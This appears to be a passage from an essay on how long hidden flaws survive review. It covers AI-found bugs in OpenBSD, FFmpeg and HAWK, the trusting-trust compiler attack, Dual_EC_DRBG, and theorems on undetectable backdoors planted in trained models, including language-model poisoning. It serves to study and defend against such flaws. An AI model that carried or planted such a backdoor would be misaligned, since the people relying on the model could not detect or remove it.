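Java's binary search failed because its proof assumed integers of unlimited size, while a computer's integers have a largest value. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found two flaws that also depended on numbers of limited size. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, since 1998. The other was in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to handle video. In July the company announced that the same model had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had been reviewing for two years.

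Experts had given OpenBSD, FFmpeg and HAWK far more attention than they gave bash. If there is a limit to the flaws people can find by searching hard, it should appear in cases like these.

### A number that was both earlier and later

Most data on the internet travels by TCP, a set of rules under which the sender numbers every byte and the receiver reports what has arrived. At first the receiver could report only how far the data was complete, so one lost packet might make the sender repeat everything after it. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver also report which ranges of bytes it has beyond the gap.

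OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, or holes, in the data the receiver has reported receiving. If the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new report arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any hole that the newly reported bytes fill. It then adds a hole to the end of the list if the report shows a further gap.

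*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes in this code. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. The missing check was normally harmless, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10.

The other mistake was in the step that adds a hole. The program attaches the new hole to the last one on the list, and the programmer had assumed that there would always be one. If a report deleted the only hole and also required a new one, the program would try to attach the new hole to nothing, and the machine would crash. In the example, no ordinary starting number would cause both, because the report would have to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the hole and after byte 20 to require a new one.

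But TCP's numbers have 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion they start again from zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD counts one number as earlier than another if going forwards is the shorter way round the circle from the first to the second. For example, a smaller circle might have the numbers 0 to 99, with a hole that starts at 10 and a highest reported byte of 20. Going forwards from 65 to 10, through 99 and 0, takes 45 steps, so 65 counts as earlier than 10. Going forwards from 20 to 65 also takes 45 steps, so 65 counts as later than 20 too.

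The byte numbers in a genuine connection are never far enough apart for this to matter. But OpenBSD did not check the start of the range, so a stranger could crash the machine by sending a number from the far side of the circle.

The repair that OpenBSD (2026) released on 25 March adds one check for each mistake. An old comment just below the second check describes the last hole as "p (and it's not NULL)", meaning that it exists. Unlike the assumption behind binary search, this one was written down where it mattered, so a reader who trusted the comment had a reason not to check whether the hole existed.

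OpenBSD classed the repair as a reliability fix. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura thought that probably nobody had ever crashed a machine this way in practice.

### Repairs a few lines away

OpenBSD's developers were maintaining this code. In August 1999 they added more checks on holes and fixed an error in the arithmetic of byte numbers. That December they corrected the check on the end of a reported range but did not add one for the start.

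In January 2005 a developer on a mailing list for NetBSD, a related system, maintained that SACK was too simple to leave room for subtle bugs in careful calculations. Stone (2005) answered "Nope" in *Re: TCP/SACK support* and pointed to trouble that SACK had caused in OpenBSD. That March, OpenBSD's developers fixed several SACK flaws, recorded in CIRCL's *CVE-2005-0960*, that let a stranger exhaust a machine's memory or crash it. They replaced some plain comparisons of byte numbers with versions that allow for wrap-around. They also began checking ordinary acknowledgements against both ends of the permitted range, but did not do the same for selective ones.

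In July 2019 OpenBSD (2019) fixed another SACK problem, which could slow a machine down. Whoever wrote the fix added two of its lines directly below the mistaken comment about the last hole.

So people worked on this function several times while thinking about security or wrap-around. But each time they were probably fixing a particular fault, and could stop once they had fixed it. They may have spent very little time asking what else could go wrong.

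Ziehau (2012), in *tcp/sack*, took a similar precaution in DragonFly BSD, another related system, by making it discard all the ranges in a SACK report if any was invalid. DragonFly's code is different, so this does not mean that anyone knew about OpenBSD's flaw, but it does suggest that a programmer needed no unusual insight to distrust these ranges.

### What a thousand runs cost

Carlini and colleagues put each program in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test its guesses. They had the model focus on a different file in each run, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain bugs. In a final run, the model judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

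About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. Any single run would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

However, $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this flaw alone, since the same runs produced several dozen other findings. The model's detection rate was also higher than one in a thousand, because most of the runs focused on other files. If only one run examined the right file, the model found the flaw on its first attempt. If 50 did and one succeeded, the rate was 2 percent per run. Anyone planning a similar search of another program would want to know which of these is closer to the actual rate.

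For comparison, if a human specialist charged $100 an hour (an invented price), $20,000 would buy 200 hours of review. At the rule-of-thumb pace of 100 lines an hour, that is enough to read 20,000 lines, a small part of an operating system.

### The 65,536th slice

FFmpeg's flaw was in its decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the squares into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a square, it sometimes needs to check the neighboring square, but only if both are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each square belongs to.

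Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices can go much higher. FFmpeg begins by filling the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is also number 65,535, and squares that belong to no slice appear to belong to it. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbour as real, writes data outside the memory set aside for it, and crashes.

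The choice of 65,535 dates from 2003, when FFmpeg added an H.264 decoder. It became a security flaw only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical, because an attacker could write only a few stray bytes and would struggle to do more than crash the program.

Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of generated videos and written papers about how to fuzz such libraries. A tool like AddressSanitizer would have reported the stray write as soon as it happened, so the fuzzers only had to produce a video that triggered it. But real videos use only a few slices per frame. A full-HD frame contains 8,160 squares, so even with one slice per square it would fall far short of 65,536 slices. Random changes to ordinary videos would hardly ever produce that many.

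Many fuzzers do better than pure chance by keeping any input that makes the program run new code, then varying it further. That does not help much here, because the 60,000th slice runs the same code as the tenth, so nothing would steer the fuzzer towards the number it needed. Running the same fuzzer on more machines would have made little difference.

OpenBSD's flaw was also hard to trigger at random. On the small circle, about one starting number in ten is both earlier than the hole and later than the last reported byte. On the real circle, if the hole starts 10,000 bytes before the last reported byte, only about one starting number in 430,000 meets both conditions, and the rest of the report must also be right to trigger the flaw.

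Someone reading FFmpeg's code could find the flaw without producing a video, by asking whether a slice could ever have the number that means "no slice". Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every human who reviewed the code had missed the flaw, and they see its discovery as evidence that language models offer something qualitatively different. That may be right when models are compared with fuzzers, but it is harder to accept for people unless we know how many had read those lines carefully since 2010.

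### HAWK

Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the digital signature schemes now in use. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to submit replacements. One submission, HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had reached the third round of review.

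HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation between two otherwise identical grids. This is easy in two dimensions but very hard in hundreds.

A symmetry of a grid is a movement that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter-turn does with squared paper. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme. They had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found one.

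The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys to restore the security they had claimed, which would have removed much of its appeal. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

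The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature, reasoning and running experiments. Two investigated the idea that turned out to matter. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work and eventually convinced the first.

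Both copies of the model had the same training, so the first copy's failure did not reflect a limit on what the model could find. If that copy had been working alone, people might have mistaken its verdict for such a limit. Human reviewers also reject ideas too early, and usually nobody else is pursuing the same idea at the same time.

Another Anthropic researcher asked the model to improve the best attacks on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used block cipher. At first the model did not attempt this and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. After several messages urging it to try harder, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Provos thought hackers had left the OpenBSD code alone for much the same reason, assuming it held no flaws that were easy to find.

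Cryptographers sometimes find serious weaknesses late without the help of AI. Anthropic cites SIKE, an earlier candidate for a NIST standard, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. So two years of review doesn't show that human experts would never have found the weakness in HAWK.

### Enough eyeballs

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up a popular belief about open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This claim is almost impossible to refute, because whenever an old bug turns up, a believer can reply that not enough people had looked. A more useful version would predict that flaws in old code become rarer as people keep looking.

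Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years, through 15 versions. At the end, 61 percent of the code had not changed since the study began, and 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

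The figures do not include the SACK flaw, which entered OpenBSD near the start of that period.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, ending in 2020, and added nine years of data on the web browser Firefox. They concluded that both were becoming more secure, although newer developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Rescorla had been more doubtful about software in general in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Rescorla's data could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate over long periods, whereas we would expect the rate to fall if vulnerabilities were running out.

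All these studies count reports, and the number of reports depends on how hard people look. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and smaller numbers for two web servers. For Mozilla and one of the servers, the number of fixes changed in proportion to the number of people making them. Perhaps there were always more flaws to find, and too few people to find and fix them. Or a rush of reports may have led Mozilla to assign more people to fixing them.

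Mozilla made about 420 security fixes to Firefox in 14 months, or 30 a month. In April 2026, after it gained access to Mythos Preview, it made 423, including one for a 20-year-old bug, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox's code is very unlikely to have become 14 times as flawed in a month, so most of the increase must have come from better searching. The earlier numbers were therefore a very poor guide to how many flaws remained.

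The raw numbers probably overstate the danger. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, but the official advisory credited Claude with only three of the vulnerabilities it listed individually, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. Many of the rest were probably minor.

### Could a person have found them?

Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen from the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Finding them had been difficult because such researchers are scarce and slow. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could at last find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

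Mozilla's engineers know their code, so their opinion deserves weight, but they formed it after seeing the bugs. Nearly any bug looks findable once somebody has explained it, including the one in binary search that Bentley and his readers missed for 20 years. Even if some researcher could have found each of the 271 bugs, it doesn't follow that any team would have found them all.

Holley's optimism also looks premature given what happened with curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its developers had used strict compiler warnings, years of fuzzing and several paid audits. In the months before May 2026, AI tools from other companies had led to another 200 to 300 bug fixes. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code.

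The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing. AI tools had found many new instances of familiar errors in curl, but no new kind of error.

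Stenberg did not conclude that curl had few vulnerabilities left. A few days earlier, his *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) had suggested a way to check. If the tools were finding nearly everything, the old flaws would soon run out, newly reported ones would mostly be recent, and the average age of flaws at discovery would fall towards zero. At curl the median had been more than seven years, according to daily.dev's *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, and Stenberg's graphs showed no sign of a fall.

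*Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release in June, including one that was 25 years old. Aisle, a company that sells AI security analysis, had found six of the 18. It told SecurityWeek (2026) that curl's easy bugs were long gone and that the rest were in places people easily forget, such as old protocols and code. The next release fixed nine more, and another 22 followed in October, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). By May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total. The next three releases added 49, although the maintainers had refused all reports in July.

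One of the 22 was serious. In rare circumstances, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's newer scanning service, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts. The flaw was a memory error in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. The May report had listed HTTP/2 among the parts it covered and had found no memory errors anywhere, so the earlier scan missed this one unless the flaw was introduced later.

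In November, the same service reported 45 vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five, all of low severity, and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg called the findings trivial and considered leaving the programme if they did not improve. The serious flaws may have been running out, though a similar guess in May would have been wrong.

### Had people reached a limit, or had nobody paid for the search?

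If these flaws survived because people had reached the limit of what they could find, we would expect specialists to have repeatedly searched the right place for the right kind of fault and found nothing. We would expect familiar kinds of fault, in places that people had reasons to skip, if the flaws survived because nobody had searched thoroughly for them.

OpenBSD fits the second description better. Programmers have known about wrap-around for decades, and nobody seems to have commissioned a search of the SACK code for flaws of any kind. The reassuring comment may have misled reviewers in the same way, but a reviewer told to doubt every comment in the function would have had a good chance of finding the flaw.

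FFmpeg had already been fuzzed with plenty of time and computing power, and more fuzzing of the usual kind was unlikely to find this flaw. There is much less reason to think that people would have missed it if they had spent more time reading the code.

HAWK is the most likely of the three to show a limit on what human reviewers can find. Its reviewers were experts looking for weaknesses, and a cryptographer who breaks a leading candidate can expect some professional credit. However, earlier work had already identified what an attacker would need, which makes it more likely that somebody would have found the attack. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, $100,000 would also have paid for 1,000 hours of specialist time. The human reviewers may not have spent that long on HAWK in total. Nobody published the hours spent reviewing HAWK, OpenBSD or FFmpeg.

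Neither the earlier reviewers nor the model had any information that a flaw existed, but Anthropic had instructed the model to look for one and could afford hundreds of runs that found nothing. A human auditor who finds nothing in a month may have trouble getting paid to continue.

An AI model found all three flaws, so the discoveries don't show whether people would have found them. More human reading would probably have been enough for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, if the readers had been looking for new faults rather than repairing known ones. For HAWK, finding the flaw might have taken people years, and the scheme could have become a standard first.

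A direct test would be to give human specialists the same budget and instruction as the model and have them search code in which it had found flaws that were still secret. Anthropic had plenty of suitable code in April, when more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed.

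## Flaws that are not in the thing being inspected

In some cases, a reviewer would see exactly the same material whether or not anything was wrong. These cases are the strongest candidates for a limit on checking that no amount of time could remove. By contrast, the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were visible to anyone who read the right lines, and the flaw in HAWK was visible to anyone who thought of the right symmetry.

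### Clean source, altered program

Reviewers usually read a program's source code because the executable compiled from it is very hard to read. They assume that the executable matches the source.

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password he knew. The login program's source code was unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the flaw.

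A suspicious reviewer might then read the compiler's source. But people usually build each new version of a compiler with the previous one. Thompson's compiler reinserted the alteration whenever it translated its own source, so he could delete the alteration from that source. This left the login program sabotaged, in his words, "with no trace in source anywhere".

Nobody could find the sabotage by reading both sources, no matter how long they spent, because it isn't in them. Thompson concluded that checking the source, however thoroughly, can't make it safe to run code from people you don't trust. He had read about the possibility of such sabotage in an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system.

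The sabotage was still in the compiler's executable, and accounts differ on whether anyone noticed it. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. Thompson had also altered the tool that people would have used to examine the executable. But according to online notes titled *Trusting Trust*, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and investigated. If the notes are right, the file's size revealed the attack, and nobody would have seen that by reading the source.

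### Compiling twice

Wheeler, who also studied the underhanded voting programs, worked out a way to detect this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling. He built on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Suppose we suspect a compiler, A, and have what is claimed to be its source code. We also need a second compiler, T, preferably written by different people.

1. Compile A's source with A itself. The result should be an exact copy of A. A sabotaged compiler can pass this step too, but if the copy isn't exact, something about the process varies between runs and the final comparison would be useless.
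2. Compile A's source with T, and call the result B. A and B will contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same job.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, C and A should be identical. Two compilers may translate a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions should print 4. A and B are likewise two versions of one program, whose output here is a compiler. In step 1, A turned its own source into A, so B should turn the same source into A too. If A contains something that isn't in its source, C will lack it and the files will differ.

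*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first presented in 2005) lists the method's assumptions. The second compiler, T, must interpret the programming language in the same way as A, the compiler being tested, at least for the features that A's source uses. The tester must use the same settings throughout, and A must always give the same output for the same input. The tester must also trust T, the computers and the comparison tool, but only up to a point. T may contain sabotage, provided that it doesn't affect the result. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

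If a different compiler originally built A, the tester compiles that older compiler's source in step 2 instead, then uses the result to compile A's source in step 3.

Wheeler applied the method to GCC 3.0.4, a version of a large and widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as the second compiler. At first the files did not match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process had reused part of an earlier result instead of rebuilding it as documented. Once he corrected this, the files matched exactly. A mismatch may therefore have an innocent cause, which can take a long time to find.

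A match shows only that the source and the executable correspond. If the source has a flaw, so does the executable, and somebody still has to read the source to find it. The tester also still has to trust whatever parts of the system the method doesn't check. Thompson pointed out that he could have altered other tools, or even the microcode inside the hardware, where sabotage would be harder to detect. Wheeler answers by treating more of the system as part of A and rebuilding all of it elsewhere, which is more work.

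Few people seem to have wanted to do that work. When the subject came up on a GCC mailing list in 2004, one person replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

### Two constants in a standard

Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for turning a little true randomness into a long series of unpredictable numbers. NIST published it in a standard in June 2006. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones.

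The standard included two constants, P and Q, with no explanation of their origin. They are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding points together. Adding s copies of Q together gives sQ. A computer can calculate sQ quickly even if s has more than 70 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it calculates sQ and outputs most of the result, then uses sP to make the next secret number. For these curves there is always some number d such that P = dQ. Somebody who knows d can take an output, try all the possibilities for the small missing part, and calculate

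d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which gives them the next secret number and everything the generator will produce from it.

The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. If Q is 7 and P is 35, then d is 5. If s is 9, the output is 63, and 5 times 63 is 315, which is also 9 times 35. Anyone can find d here by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody has a practical way to do the equivalent division for points on the curve.

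However, a designer can know the secret number without dividing, by choosing it first and calculating Q from it and P. They can also pick Q at random and never learn the number. Both methods are equally likely to produce any particular Q. So if an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the designer has the number, they should still think so however long they study Q.

### What reviewers knew about it

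In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, explained the problem in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They said they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting in a back door. They didn't know how the designer had chosen Q, so they couldn't say whether the designer knew the secret number.

Some of the people working on the standard had seen the problem earlier. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstructed the history from emails and drafts, many of which became public only in 2014. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that it could have come from an open method, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly.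 Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not seen at the time why this mattered. Two people at the company Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005, and according to Kelsey, Ferguson reported it to a standards committee that year.

Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, wrote in a draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" on this part of it, and asked whether Johnson, another colleague or someone from the NSA could check the text. The NSA had supplied the constants, and NIST was also relying on it for some of its expert advice.

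After the 2007 talk, NIST told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers, and left the method in the standard. That may well have been true, but even if the NSA had kept the numbers, examining the constants could not have revealed it.

Even without that evidence, ordinary review had found good reasons to reject the method before NIST published it. The generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in March 2006 the mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen had shown that its output was measurably biased. Bernstein and colleagues add that a random-number generator should not have a skeleton key, whoever holds it. The limit on what reviewers could learn from the constants mattered only because NIST treated the missing fact as reassuring.

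In September 2013, newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST's *Supplemental ITL Bulletin for September 2013* (2013) acknowledged that the standard had not explained where the constants came from, and strongly advised people to stop using the method. NIST (2014) announced on 21 April that it had removed the method from a draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. The final revision was published in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

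The secret number for the published constants has never become public. To test whether the back door would work in real software, researchers therefore had to replace the constants with their own, made from a number they knew. With a small cluster of computers, they could break encrypted web connections in about a second to three hours, depending on the software and on what the attacker already knew.

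### Constants that anyone can reproduce

A designer can show in advance where Q came from by generating it with a public procedure. For example, they can put a published phrase through a hash function, which scrambles its input into an unpredictable number, and convert the result into a point on the curve. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it gives the same Q. The designer gets a point without learning its secret number, and trying many phrases wouldn't help, because they would still have to find the secret number for each resulting point.

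In a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey called this the "obvious choice" in hindsight. But the standard kept the original constants because at least one company had already built products with them and the threat had not seemed real. An appendix explained how users could generate their own constants, but as far as NIST knew, nobody did. Users had little reason to, because the standard advised against it and NIST's certification rules required the original constants.

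Shumow and Ferguson had suggested a different repair, outputting only about half of each result. Even someone who knew the secret number would then have far too many possibilities to try. This would have made the generator safer without anyone having to find out whether the NSA had the number.

### Missing information and hard computation

An auditor of Dual_EC_DRBG might ask what the secret number is. The points P and Q determine it completely, so the auditor already has all the information needed to find it, but computing it is hard. The best general methods known take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps for the smallest of the standard's curves. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about ten trillion years.

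The other question is whether anybody already knew the number, and the auditor doesn't have the information to answer it. With unlimited computing power, the auditor could work out the number and break the generator, but still wouldn't know whether the designer already knew it. (An obvious pattern in the number might be a clue, but a careful designer would choose one at random.) Likewise, a faster computer wouldn't help someone who has only the source of Thompson's login program, because the source contains no information about which compiler built it.

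A human reviewer with a deadline has no hope of finding a flaw that takes a hard computation to detect, or one that depends on a fact missing from the material. No new method or machine can recover a missing fact, but the limit set by hard computation assumes that nobody will find a much better method, and this assumption sometimes fails. The experts who reviewed HAWK believed that attacking it would take far more work than it did. A large quantum computer could also solve the problem behind Dual_EC_DRBG's constants.

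### Backdoors in trained models

Machine-learning models raise both problems. Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The company might give the model a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as a few cents on the amount, turns a refusal into an approval. The bank could test the model on thousands of ordinary applications without finding the change that triggers the backdoor.

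*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no practical test will detect, provided certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In some cases, this holds even when the tester can examine the whole model.

This limit comes from how hard the computation is. The theorem covers any tester with realistic computing power, whether a person, a team or an AI system, but not one with unlimited power. The proofs for testers who can see everything cover models with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than current language models.

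A newer result comes closer to a case where the information needed to detect the flaw is missing. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for one class of deep networks, the honest and backdoored versions can be almost identical statistically. If the statistical distance between them were 1 percent, even the best possible test on a model equally likely to be either would be right at most 50.5 percent of the time, however much computing power it used.

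An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the secret pattern that the dishonest trainer uses. But honestly trained networks of this class contain such patterns too, so finding one would not show that the trainer knew about it. The inspector faces much the same problem as the auditor who has worked out the secret number for Dual_EC_DRBG. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could reveal the pattern to prove that they had trained the model.

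These theorems don't cover every backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which is how most published backdoors in language models work. Such an attacker has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the secret rule through ordinary training. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn.

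Kaneko's result shows that the defender could reconstruct the rule once they had those examples, but not that they could get the examples by inspecting the model. The examples might come from an investigation after an attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to clean a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor. They compared this to washing your hands without checking for germs first, since washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise. They credited the comparison to Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 theorem.

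Their method grew out of an older trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers to a random 15 percent of questions, and we want 27 + 15. We pick a random number, say 40, and have the program compute 27 + 40 and 15 − 40, then add the two answers, 67 and −25. The 40s cancel out, leaving 42. If errors are independent, all three steps will be right about 61 percent of the time. We can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, which after 101 rounds will be wrong at most about 1 percent of the time. Sabotaging 27 + 15 in particular would hardly affect the result, because we almost never ask the program that question directly.

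The trick works because addition has a known structure, which lets us replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can clean a model if the true answers roughly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. They also showed that such methods need some assumption about the true answers. Loan decisions might come close to a weighted sum, but nobody has shown that the answers we want from a language model have any such structure.

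The 2022 paper describes simpler remedies, each with a drawback. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This is feasible when the company provides only computing power, but much harder when the customer is also paying for its expertise. The customer could train the model a little more after delivery, but some backdoors remain afterwards. The customer could also add random noise to each input, but this helps only if they know roughly how large a change to the input triggers the backdoor.

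All of these remedies either control how the model is made or treat it after delivery. The same is true outside machine learning. Wheeler's method rebuilds the compiler using a second compiler, a public procedure fixes how the designer generates Q, and shortening the generator's output makes the secret number useless.

### Where more hours could not help

Nobody recorded how many hours reviewers spent on the source code at Bell Labs or on Dual_EC_DRBG. The missing figures hardly matter, because no amount of time reading the source or studying the constants could have shown whether there was a backdoor.

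Advance warning would not have helped either. The group at Bell Labs presumably had none. Several people working on Dual_EC_DRBG knew by 2005 exactly what to worry about, and they could show that a backdoor was possible, but they could not tell from the standard whether one existed. In the theorems about models, even a tester who knows in advance that half of the models have backdoors can do little better than guessing.

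Evidence from outside the material being inspected exposed the flaws. Thompson described his own attack, and leaked memos pointed to the NSA. If the story about the growing compiler is true, the clue was in the executable, which reviewers of source code don't normally examine.

More of the same checking would therefore not have exposed the backdoor in Thompson's compiler or shown who knew the secret number. It might in principle find the backdoors described in the 2022 theorem, but only with more computing power than anyone is likely to have.

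What reviewers can find here depends more on the material they inspect than on their skill. A mediocre engineer with a second compiler could detect sabotage that the best reader of source code would miss. A reviewer who asks how something was made, and insists on being able to repeat the process, may get an answer in an afternoon. When Kelsey asked where Q came from, Johnson replied within half an hour.

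## What more time, more reviewers and different methods each add

The table below sets out how long each flaw lasted, how much checking it is known to have survived, and what finally exposed it.

| Flaw | Time exposed | Reviewer-hours | Did reviewers know of a flaw? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Just over 2 years | Not recorded | No | Outside security researchers |
| Shellshock | 25 years | Not recorded, probably few | No | A researcher thinking about a related flaw |
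| Hard bug in Pvote | 2 days | 20 or 33 | Yes | The people who planted it |
| Start-up option in Hack-a-Vote | 1 week | Not recorded | Yes | The students who planted it |
| Ryan Cumings's voting program | About 15 years | Not recorded | Yes | Closer reading by Wheeler |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 6 to 8 years | Not recorded | Only from 1997 | A counterexample |
| Voevodsky's lemma | About 7 years | Not recorded | No | Step-by-step checking with the author present |
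| Gap in the Kepler proof | About 10 years | Perhaps 7,200 (a guess) | No | Rewriting the proof for a computer |
| Needham–Schroeder protocol | 17 years | Not recorded | Only in general terms | A new assumption about the intruder |
| Binary search | 20 years | Not recorded | Only in general terms | A crash |
| OpenBSD's SACK code | 27 years | Not recorded | No | An AI model |
| FFmpeg's video decoder | 16 years | Not recorded, plus heavy fuzzing | No | An AI model |
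| HAWK | 2 years | Not recorded | No | An AI model |
| Thompson's compiler | Unknown | Not recorded | Presumably not | The attacker's own account |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 7 years | Not recorded | They suspected one | Leaked memos |

Only Pvote has a recorded number of review hours. Reviewers almost certainly spent more time carefully reading its 100 lines in two days than people spent carefully reading the faulty part of bash in 25 years.

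Knowing that a flaw existed did not reliably lead people to it. The Pvote reviewers had been told that the marked lines contained a bug. The organisers of the 2004 voting contest knew that Cumings had cheated but still blamed the wrong lines.

In at most four of the 15 rows (Heartbleed, Shellshock, Cumings's program and Voevodsky's lemma), the flaw was exposed by someone reading in roughly the way earlier readers had. A different method, an accident or an insider exposed the others. This is partly because mistakes that a second reader catches quickly rarely become well known. To find out what an extra hour or reader usually adds, we need studies that counted the flaws.

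### More time for the same reviewer

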